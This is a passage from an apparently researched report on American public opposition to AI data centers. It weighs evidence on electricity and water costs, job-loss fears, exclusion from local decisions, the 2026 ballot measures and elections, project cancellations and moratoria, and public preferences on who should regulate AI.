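Customers also pay for new power lines. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) describes a Cornell University study of four large American grids, which found that data centers caused $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025 but paid about $3 billion. The formulas that divide such costs often rely on past consumption, which data centers that are not yet built do not have. West Virginia and Ohio had some of the largest increases in cost, although their residents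 report using generative AI less than people in most other states.

These costs could grow considerably. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas and finds that they would add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to residential costs in one representative case, or about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The increase is only 0.92 cents if developers can build new gas power stations near the data centers.

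Someone in Virginia who blamed a higher bill on data centers in 2022 was therefore probably wrong, while someone in New Jersey who did so in 2026 was at least partly right. Blame rose sharply just as the new charges were reaching customers, which fits the cost explanation, but news coverage of data centers was also increasing.

Electricity bills do not explain well why people oppose a particular data center, however. Kantra reports in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* that New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio help pay for grid upgrades linked to data centers in Virginia. A New Jersey town that turns a developer away may save its residents almost nothing if the developer builds elsewhere on the same grid. If bills drive the opposition, anger should spread across whole regions and be aimed at utilities, regulators and state politicians as much as at the site next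 door.

### Water

Beliefs about water use are harder to check because the records are poor. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, note that individual American data centers do not report their water use reliably or consistently. Amazon publishes a worldwide average of 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour, but residents cannot tell from that average how much a nearby site will take from the local supply.

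Public authorities have sometimes kept data centers' water use secret. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop *The Oregonian* newspaper from obtaining Google's water records, arguing that the records were a trade secret. The city gave up the following year, and the records showed that Google's data centers had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Residents would have been right to guess that the data centers used an enormous amount, and national averages would have badly misled them.

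The fear looks less well founded in Kenilworth, if CoreWeave's closed cooling system works as the mayor says. Closed systems recirculate their water but can need more electricity, which many power stations use water to generate. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that generating electricity for American data centers consumed about 211 billion gallons of water in 2023, roughly twelve times what the centers used on site. Most of that water comes from outside the towns where the data centers are.

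The cost and misinformation explanations overlap with exclusion, because when a developer or council withholds cost figures, residents have to guess, and some will guess wrong.

### Layoffs and the fear of replacement

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 121,000 job cuts blamed on AI in the first ten months of 2026. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December. Goldman's count averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, though people who lose jobs in fields such as copywriting cannot easily move into trades such as electrical work.

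Both counts depend on what employers say, which is weak evidence of what caused a layoff. Some executives may blame AI because that sounds better than admitting they hired too many people, while those who fear bad publicity have a reason to hide AI's role and can call the cut a restructuring. In March 2025 New York State added a checkbox about automation to the form that employers must file before a mass layoff, and no employer ticked it for at least the first few months.

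Around seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce employment. Far too few people have lost a job to AI for personal experience to explain this, even if the true number is several times higher, so most people are reacting to a loss they expect.

Expecting AI to replace jobs can affect politics by itself. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI replaces more work than it creates were less satisfied with democracy, even after the researchers allowed for differences in politics, background and views on technology. People who are unhappy with their government might also be gloomier about AI, so the survey cannot show which attitude causes the other.

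Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States. They told some participants that AI replaces labour and others that it creates labour. The first group reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with the future of AI. Because the experiments compared a negative description with a positive one, the difference could partly come from the positive description making people more confident. The experiments also measured only one reaction in a survey, so they can't show how long the effect lasts.

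The fall in willingness to engage counts against the view that fear of unemployment leads directly to backlash. Workers who fear losing their jobs may give up on politics unless a union or campaign gives them a way to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between opinion and action in the United States, Germany and Italy. Almost 43% of its 11,418 respondents said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% followed the link and signed one.

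Workers expect to lose more than money. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the pay, while the others cared more about purpose, companionship or status. When these other workers expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, they were more pessimistic about politics, and more inclined to call the system "rigged", than workers who cared mainly about pay. This may help explain why some nurses resent software that would not reduce their wages, though the survey shows only that these attitudes are correlated. Jacobs works at both Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

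### Exclusion

The best test of whether exclusion drives opposition would compare data centers that impose the same costs but were approved through different processes. There is still little research on public opinion about data centers, so the strongest evidence comes from laboratory experiments and disputes over wind farms, which don't involve AI and apply only by analogy.

Psychologists have studied procedural justice, the fairness of a decision-making process, since the 1970s. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work task with a target. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the target, some could comment only afterwards, when nothing they said could change it, and others could not comment at all. Students who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who commented afterwards thought it fairer than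 those who could not comment did.

The students had little to lose, so their experiment may not show that a developer would benefit from holding a pointless hearing. Other experiments, beginning with Robert Folger's in 1977, found that a chance to speak can make people angrier if they keep losing anyway. Residents of Olyphant, whose council settled with a developer despite their pleas, may well have reacted that way.

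Wind farms are a closer comparison because they also bring noise, construction and a changed landscape. Ben Hoen and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,705 people who lived within five miles of an American wind turbine. Only 8% viewed the local project negatively, and people who thought the planning process had been fair were more positive. This is consistent with the exclusion explanation, but people who like turbines may remember the planning process as fairer than it was.

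Ulf Liebe, Anna Bartczak and Jürgen Meyerhoff (2017) avoided that problem with an experiment in which people in Germany and Poland judged imaginary wind projects with randomly varied features. Respondents were more willing to accept turbines when residents could take part in the planning. Their answers also depended on who owned the turbines and who used the electricity, so they cared about who benefited as well as whether the process was fair. Results for data centers could differ because many people who dislike a local wind farm approve of clean energy, while some opponents of a data center object to AI itself.

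More direct evidence comes from the Reddit discussions that Koyama and colleagues collected for *The Infrastructure Divide*, 798 posts and 102,328 comments over more than a decade. They used an AI model to sort the posts by attitude, after checking it against two people's judgements of 300 posts. It classed 246 posts as opposed to data centers, 96 as favourable and the rest as neither. A second program then grouped the opposing posts by argument:

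- water, power and other scarce resources, 43%;
- secrecy and disputed approvals, 34%;
- political opposition, such as calls for a moratorium, 13%;
- who profits and who pays, 8%.

A third is a large share for complaints about process, which seldom appear among the reasons in Gallup's poll. The difference may arise because people start to care about process once they have a real project to argue about, and many of the Reddit posts concerned real projects.

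The percentages call for caution, however. The researchers told the model to count any post that raised concerns about resources, costs or health as opposed, so costs were bound to feature prominently. The categories also overlap. Their example of a post about secrecy complains that the government of New Brunswick, Canada, was trying to attract a data center while warning residents of power shortages, which is as much about electricity as about process. Reddit users are also not a representative sample of the people who live near data centers.

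### What happens when people get more information

The public knows little enough about AI to leave plenty of room for misinformation. When Battiston and colleagues asked people how systems such as ChatGPT work, only 24% of the control group chose the correct answer out of three, that the systems use prediction techniques. But for misinformation to explain the opposition, people would also have to change their minds when they learned more.

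In a November 2023 experiment, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and told a random selection of them how AI might benefit different kinds of workers (*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 2026). The information made no substantial difference to what they expected AI to do to the economy. The largest group, 37.5%, expected AI to replace workers' skills, cut wages and hiring, and make products worse and more expensive, with only companies benefiting. Another 33.5% expected it to improve workers' skills and products, although many of them also expected less hiring.

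Political arguments had more effect. Battiston and colleagues showed people a statement by a fictional politician about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements were arguments about an uncertain future, so these results do not measure the effect of correcting a false belief. The shifts also look modest compared with the 64% who wanted intervention without reading any statement.

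Using AI may change people's attitudes more than reading about it does. In an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*) had some participants use generative AI. Those who used it became more positive about the technology and no more worried about their own jobs, but also more supportive of progressive social policy. This suggests that people can come to like AI while wanting more protection from its effects.

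None of these experiments gave people facts about data centers. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, came closer by asking 15 people to play residents preparing for a town meeting. Participants had maps, documents and AI tools that supplied evidence on water, power and local conditions. Many recommended approval with conditions, such as disclosure of water use or a community benefits agreement, a contract in which the developer promises the locality money, jobs or limits on the project. The group was tiny, and no one's own town was at stake. Still, the result suggests that good information may lead people to make specific demands more often than to give full support.

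Teaching may work better than a single message. In a 2019 study by Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues, students who spent five weeks learning the science of genetically modified food became more favourable to it. This lends some support to the deficit model, but few voters would take a course that long on data centers.

People also judge new information in light of what they already think about technology. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed how 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Kenya, Indonesia and Peru, answered when asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. About 57% of those who gave an opinion said it was good. The best predictor of people's answers was whether they thought that science and technology in general make the world better, which was among the leading predictors in every country.

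Other values had less consistent effects. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven groups with similar values and circumstances, without using their views on AI, and confidence in institutions separated supporters from critics in some groups but not in others. Favourable opinion ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, so most of the disagreement was between people who otherwise had much in common. The data are provisional, and the exploratory analysis cannot show what causes anyone's opinion. A person who thinks AI is bad for humanity may also never oppose a data center. Still, the results give companies little reason to expect the same message to persuade everyone.

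### Which explanation fits which group

Costs best explain opposition among electricity customers in regions such as PJM, where data centers have added to people's bills. Better public meetings would not lower those bills. The cost explanation also fits people who live beside a site, because noise, traffic and lost land affect them far more than people a few miles away.

Exclusion is probably the main reason these neighbours' dislike turns into organised opposition. In Kenilworth, residents who learned of the project eleven months after the planning vote had a grievance against the borough as well as the company, and every cancelled or shortened meeting gave them another. The evidence for the role of exclusion is weaker than the evidence on bills, because it rests on individual disputes, Reddit posts and analogies with wind farms.

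Workers mainly oppose AI because they fear it will replace them, though this has not yet happened to most of them. The threat is easier to see for truck drivers, who can look at the vehicle that might replace them, than for office workers, who may have only forecasts. Fear of replacement can also make people withdraw from politics, so whether workers resist probably depends as much on having a union as on the size of the threat.

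Misinformation explains less of the opposition than many executives think, though some beliefs are fairly called misinformation, such as the idea that data centers caused most of the rise in American electricity prices before 2025. It may matter most among the 17% of respondents in Borwein and colleagues' survey who did not know what AI would do to companies, customers or workers. These respondents were more often older women with little education and low incomes. They have no settled view that a false story or a correction would have to overcome.

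Most of the 71% who oppose a local data center probably belong to none of these groups, because no developer has proposed one near them. They have no hearing to complain about and no local project to blame for their costs. Their opposition seems to come mainly from worry about the environment and, judging by the international data, from their general view of technology.

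## Whether opposition slows AI companies down

Opposition can be widespread without slowing AI companies down much. It slows a company down only if the company gets less computing power than it otherwise would have, gets it later or pays more for it. In 2026 opponents won nearly every local vote on data centers, and developers gave up projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But over the same period, developers started building about twice as much data center capacity as they had in the previous twelve months.

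### The local votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. They favoured tighter limits in 40 of them, according to CNBC and Ballotpedia figures reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

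Some later reports give higher totals. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) says that voters approved 44 restrictions, citing the research firm Redbud Consulting. Redbud used a longer list, which already had 45 measures on election night according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, so the higher total does not mean that late results changed the outcome. Ballotpedia found 50 measures on ballots across the whole of 2026, according to Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026). Voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November, 46 in favour of limits. The best figures are therefore 40 of 41 for November and 46 of 47 for the year so far, and Harwood is the exception in both.

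Few Americans had a chance to vote on these measures. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, counted 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. Their article gives conflicting totals for the number of measures, so the vote count is probably approximate. About 112 million people voted in the 2022 midterms, so if turnout was similar in 2026, roughly one voter in 400 voted on a data center measure.

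These voters also lived in places that had chosen to hold a vote, and a town that is content with its data center has little reason to hold one. Weak campaigns often fail before election day. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents of a rezoning collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

This selection may have mattered less than expected. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, almost the same as the 77% in the local votes. The local results are probably a fair guide to how many people dislike the idea of a data center nearby, but they don't measure how many care about it more than about other issues.

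Many of the measures are limited. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that some last only for a fixed period, such as 180 days, and that others apply only to data centers that draw more than a set amount of power, typically 25 megawatts. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that in Ohio, which held 21 of the 41 votes, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury adopted 25-megawatt caps, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua chose outright bans. A 25-megawatt cap restricts an AI company almost as much as a ban, because the largest AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts or more.

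A cap or ban doesn't necessarily stop a project that already has its permits, because state law often gives the developer a "vested right" to finish it under the old rules. Officials elsewhere may pay more attention to the fact that Piqua residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion data center for Meta.

### The races for governor and Congress

Candidates who had campaigned against data centers won several of the most important races:

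- In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium on new data centers, unseated Governor Greg Abbott.
- In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by 50% to 45.1% after calling the incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Amy Acton won the governorship on a promise of a "conditional moratorium", under which companies would have to pay all utility costs and employ only union labour, according to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*.
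- In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms, who wants to pause construction, won the governorship. Democrats also gained control of the commission that regulates the state's utilities for the first time since 1996, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.
- In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat. He had supported a local moratorium and called for federal regulation of the industry.

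All of these candidates were Democrats, and Democrats did well almost everywhere that year. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses midterm elections and that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. These conditions would also have helped a Democrat who never mentioned data centers.

The exit poll may overstate how much data centers mattered. In it, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but a voter can call half a dozen issues "major". Democrats also rated the issue as more important than Republicans did, and many of them would have voted for a Democrat anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that in polls before the election, voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their vote.

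Texas voters also had a less clear choice than the result suggests, because Abbott himself had halted permits for data centers by election day. Slade and colleagues found at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had backed a national moratorium, 17 of whom took their seats from the other party. They did not count the candidates who backed one and lost, so it is impossible to tell from their count whether the promise helped.

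A better test would compare the results of candidates who campaigned against data centers with those of other Democrats in similar places. Even that might not separate the effect of data centers from that of the cost of living, because candidates such as El-Sayed presented data centers as one reason life had become expensive. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that it was "difficult to draw a direct causal line" from data centers to candidates' defeats. Politicians may still conclude that data centers make candidates lose, and that belief could change policy whether or not it is true.

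### The industry's election spending

Much of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), these super PACs spent $79 million on 68 races for Congress. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

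The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite his side's larger spending, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for Leading the Future. The race accounted for more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries, according to figures in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

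In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The industry's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two funds linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans whom the network supported in Montana and North Carolina also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

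But most of the Republicans whom Public First supported in close races also lost, which is another sign that party mattered more than AI. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of AI regulation, these candidates should have done better, although few voters would have known which fund had backed whom.

Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed still won. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that such funds raise their success rates by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency fund that Leading the Future was modelled on, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but in only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

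Totals that combine AI and cryptocurrency election spending make AI's losses look larger than they were. In an early count, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency funds had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Cryptocurrency funds spent about $64 million of the losing total against Brown in Ohio.

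Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the wasted money hardly matters to the companies. Random Length News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the largest technology companies expected to invest more than $800 billion in data centers and AI in 2026. $79 million is about a hundredth of one per cent of that. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election and plans to spend again in 2028.

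### Blocked, delayed and cancelled projects

Opponents can cost the industry far more by stopping construction. Several research groups count the affected projects, and their totals differ widely. Data Center Watch, which sells reports on local opposition, counts projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Fortune (2026) reports its figures for 2025, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the following quarter, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports its figures for the spring.

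Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that Heatmap Pro, a data service, counts only projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports a third count, by a firm called Relae. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives a value, apparently for the same projects.

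| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion |
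| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 only | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap Pro's total for the same three months is about twice Relae's. The totals are hard to estimate partly because only about 60% of projects disclose their costs, so Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low. The trend during 2026 is also unclear, since Data Center Watch's total nearly halved from the first quarter to the second. The increase over several years is much clearer. Heatmap Pro found six cancellations in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

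#### How much of the planned investment this is

Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* puts planned investment at about $3 trillion across 3,146 American projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The $260 billion of cancelled projects equals about 9% of that.

The share of planned investment that is cancelled could grow. Heatmap estimates that projects worth roughly $1 trillion now face sustained or meaningful opposition. About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 ended in cancellation. At that rate, developers would cancel another $500 billion of projects, or about a sixth of the planned investment. This calculation is rough because the two databases may not cover the same projects and developers keep proposing new ones.

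Developers hoped to spend the $260 billion, probably over several years, whereas technology companies are actually spending the $800 billion they expected to invest in 2026. Comparing the two figures would misleadingly suggest that opponents had stopped about a third of that investment. Cancellations usually come while developers are still buying land or seeking zoning approval. In the cases from early 2026 that Uptime Institute (2026) reviewed, nobody had yet invested in buildings or equipment.

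#### Why a delayed or relocated project is not a lost one

Data Center Watch adds the full value of a delayed project to its total, but a delay costs much less than that. If a $1 billion data center opens a year late and its investors could have earned 10% elsewhere, the delay costs them roughly $90 million. An AI lab racing its competitors might lose more, especially if it has already bought chips that will soon be out of date.

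Opposition may set AI companies back even less when they relocate a project. If two towns refuse a data center and a third accepts it, a count of cancellations may include two defeats even though the company gets its data center.

Some projects go ahead at their original site despite local opposition. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and that construction began weeks later. Saline is the site of the Stargate campus for Oracle and OpenAI, where the developer started another 461 megawatts in October 2026.

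Companies find it harder to relocate data centers as more places resist them. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026) reports that Scotland has frozen planning permission for the largest new data centers and that a Danish law could put data centers last in the queue for electricity. In Seoul, after months of protests in one district, officials said a proposed site would need the consent of most residents within 200 metres. But the city also named AI data centers as one of its three main investment priorities, so the rule may affect where companies build more than how much they build.

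### Moratoria and their legal status

More than 300 American cities, towns and counties have banned data centers or imposed a moratorium on them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). Some of these decisions are vulnerable in court. Hill County, Texas, passed a one-year ban on data centers in rural areas but repealed it after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

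State moratoria rest on firmer authority and cover far more land. New York imposed the first in July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which pauses state permits for data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more. The order was still delaying projects in early October. A governor can generally withdraw an executive order without the legislature, so the pause could end quickly.

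Texas followed in August, when Abbott paused about 1,800 projects until officials had studied their effects on the power grid, water systems and nearby communities. On 21 September he also told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits. The pause did not stop all construction, since work began on a 450-megawatt building in Abilene in October. Hinojosa wants a moratorium that lasts until the legislature passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. If the legislature doesn't pass them before its session ends in mid-2027, the moratorium could last much longer than she intends.

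According to MultiState, Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The next governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause.

By late November, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had imposed or promised a pause, and those states hold 41% of the country's planned data center capacity, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). Cleanview uses satellite images to track construction. Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45%.

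Both figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Most of the promises concern projects that have not started, and Acton's version would let a company build if it met her conditions. Construction unions are also lobbying against moratoria, which Congress could try to override.

### Whether construction has slowed

Cleanview's images are the best evidence of whether opposition has reduced building. Developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of data center capacity between July and September 2026, 28% less than the record 11.7 gigawatts of the previous quarter. (New York City's demand for power peaks at about 10 gigawatts.) The drop came as cancellations were increasing and the first state moratoria took effect, as one would expect if opposition were starting to slow construction.

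But the summer was the third-busiest quarter on record, with 55% more capacity started than a year earlier. In October developers started another 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly total ever. If November and December are similar, the last quarter of 2026 will set a record of about 14 gigawatts.

Three very large buildings made up more than a third of October's total, so one such project starting a few weeks earlier or later can change a quarter's figures considerably. A quarterly fall can also have causes other than opposition, such as a shortage of grid connections or equipment.

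Data centers under construction in the United States will add 58 gigawatts of capacity to the 65 gigawatts in operation. Even if developers started no more, capacity would grow by almost 90% as these opened. Americans' use of chatbots has also risen, so users have not yet given companies much reason to build less.

Opposition has had a clearer effect on what companies expect to pay. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure for its data centers and asked lawmakers for rules that would build trust with communities. If it keeps the promise, OpenAI will pay more for each data center but may get permission to build more easily.

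AI stocks also lost trillions of dollars in value in a sell-off after the election, according to FOX 2 Detroit. Investors may have sold partly because they feared moratoria, but they were also reacting to a new Congress in which some Democrats had promised to subpoena technology executives.

Some companies may benefit when a town refuses a data center. National Law Review reports early signs that fully permitted data centers are becoming more valuable, because new limits protect them from competition and may let their owners charge higher rents. An AI company that already owns large sites could therefore gain an advantage over one that still has to rent or build.

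### What would show a real constraint

Until 2028, the amount of computing power in operation will be a poor measure of the effect of opposition, because so many data centers are already under construction. Any effect should appear sooner in construction starts. Developers started building 38 gigawatts of capacity in the twelve months before Cleanview's November analysis. If starts stayed well below that level through 2027 and 2028 while technology companies still wanted to expand, something other than weak demand would be holding construction back.

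Comparing states would help show whether opposition caused a fall in data center starts. If it did, starts should fall most in the nine states where pauses have been imposed or promised. If starts rose by the same amount elsewhere, opponents would have moved data centers without reducing their number. Researchers could also follow each cancelled project for a year or two to see whether the developer built it somewhere else, which current totals for cancelled projects don't show.

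If data center construction fell, the price of renting computing power would help show whether the cause was opposition or a drop in demand. The price should fall if AI companies wanted fewer data centers, and rise if they wanted more but could not get permission to build them. A shortage of chips or grid connections could also reduce construction and raise the price, so the price is useful only alongside the comparison between states.

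## What makes people accept AI companies and their overseers

Opponents have made data centers more expensive for companies and riskier for politicians, so both now have practical reasons to seek arrangements opponents would accept. Reformers usually suggest making overseers independent of the industry, letting the public take part in decisions, giving workers bargaining power, or compensating people who are left worse off. Researchers have seldom measured whether any of these makes people more accepting. They have better evidence on what kind of regulation people would choose.

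### A choice between imaginary regulations

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals with randomly varied features. The two political scientists, who work at Swedish universities, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. One pair looked like this:

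| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

Someone who picks Proposal 1 may care about safety, prefer government or want national rules, and one choice isn't enough to tell which. But the survey software combined the features at random, so safety appeared about as often with technology firms as with government. Over roughly 128,000 comparisons, the other features balance out, so if people still choose safety proposals more often, safety itself must be the reason.

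People chose proposals that favoured safety about 56% of the time and those that favoured innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. They preferred government to technology firms by only about 3 points. The gaps vary considerably between countries, as these figures in percentage points show. A minus sign means people preferred technology firms.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms |
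|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22 | 5 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 |
| United States | 17 | 3 |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 |
| India | 3 | 2 |
| China | 1 | 10 |

The results for safety in India and China, and for government in India and South Africa, are too close to zero to rule out chance. Brazil's slight preference for firms is less likely to be due to chance.

Preferences also varied with how the AI would be used. Respondents preferred government by about 5 points for policing and 3 for warfare, but had no clear preference for the workplace. Biały and colleagues found a related pattern when they reviewed earlier studies: people were more wary of AI where it might threaten civil liberties. Perhaps people want an accountable government to control AI that can lead to an arrest or a death, and see workplace software as more of a business matter. But respondents could not choose a union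 or a workers' committee, and most American voters in the AFL-CIO's poll wanted workers to have a say.

The preference for government also looks fragile in other ways. It was stronger for the second and third subjects people considered than for the first, where the published estimates imply a gap of less than one point. It was also about 9 points stronger among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these.

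Most respondents cared far more about what a regulation was for than about who wrote it, which is evidence against the view that people mainly object to private companies making the rules. But the experiment included only two possible authors, and a parliament, an independent agency or a referendum might have appealed to respondents more than "government authorities". It also measured only which regulation people preferred, and they can accept a regulation that isn't their first choice.

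### Why people want a government they doubt to regulate AI

The conjoint experiment's American results seem to conflict with Pew's. Americans in the experiment slightly preferred government to technology firms. Two months later, Gottfried and colleagues found that more Americans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI than in companies to develop it responsibly.

Both results make sense if people can want the government to have the job without expecting it to do the job well, as British polls suggest many do.

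Lundgren and Tallberg have some evidence that people make this distinction. Their respondents generally trusted technology companies more than their government, yet even the half with the most trust in the companies slightly preferred government authority. Trust still had some effect, since people who trusted their government more also preferred its authority more strongly.

Changes in American opinion support the same explanation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that the share of Democrats without confidence in government regulation of AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Between those years, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The rise among Democrats is much more likely to reflect doubt that this particular government would regulate AI well than a new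 belief that governments have no right to regulate it.

If so, American regulators need to persuade people that officials will regulate AI properly, whichever party is in power, more than they need to persuade them that regulating AI is a government's job.

### Independence

People have reason to suspect that a regulator will be lenient with an industry it also promotes. In 1954, Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private nuclear power and to keep it safe. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, critics revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted the emergency cooling systems of reactors it was licensing. In 1974, Congress voted to abolish the commission, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency.

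The split does not seem to have made Americans more accepting of nuclear power. Polls showed majority support for new plants in the mid-1970s, but support declined over the rest of the decade. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the new regulator had kept some of the old promotional attitudes and sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the old commission. It is hard to know whether the public would eventually have trusted the regulator if the accident had not happened.

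Britain's experience with food regulation was more encouraging. Until 2000 its agriculture ministry looked after the interests of both farmers and consumers. During the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, ministers repeatedly told the public that British beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger on camera. In March 1996 the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle.

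The next government moved responsibility for food safety from the ministry to a new Food Standards Agency, which opened in 2000. The agency's board meets in public, and the law lets it publish the advice it gives ministers. The agency's own surveys found rising confidence in its early years. In recent surveys, roughly seven in ten or more of the people who know something about the agency trust it to do its job. Its independence may not fully explain this trust, because BSE was already declining in cattle when the agency opened and British beef had become safer.

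Two cases cannot establish why one regulator gained trust and the other did not. But the Food Standards Agency let people judge its independence, since anyone could watch its board or compare its advice with what ministers did. A regulator that formally separates from its old department but keeps the same staff, habits and secrecy gives people much less evidence of its independence.

The main government institutes that test AI models are still closer to the Atomic Energy Commission, because they belong to departments that also promote the industry. Britain's is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and America's is part of the Department of Commerce. The White House Accord makes oversight even less independent by letting AI companies choose and pay their own auditors.

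### Public participation

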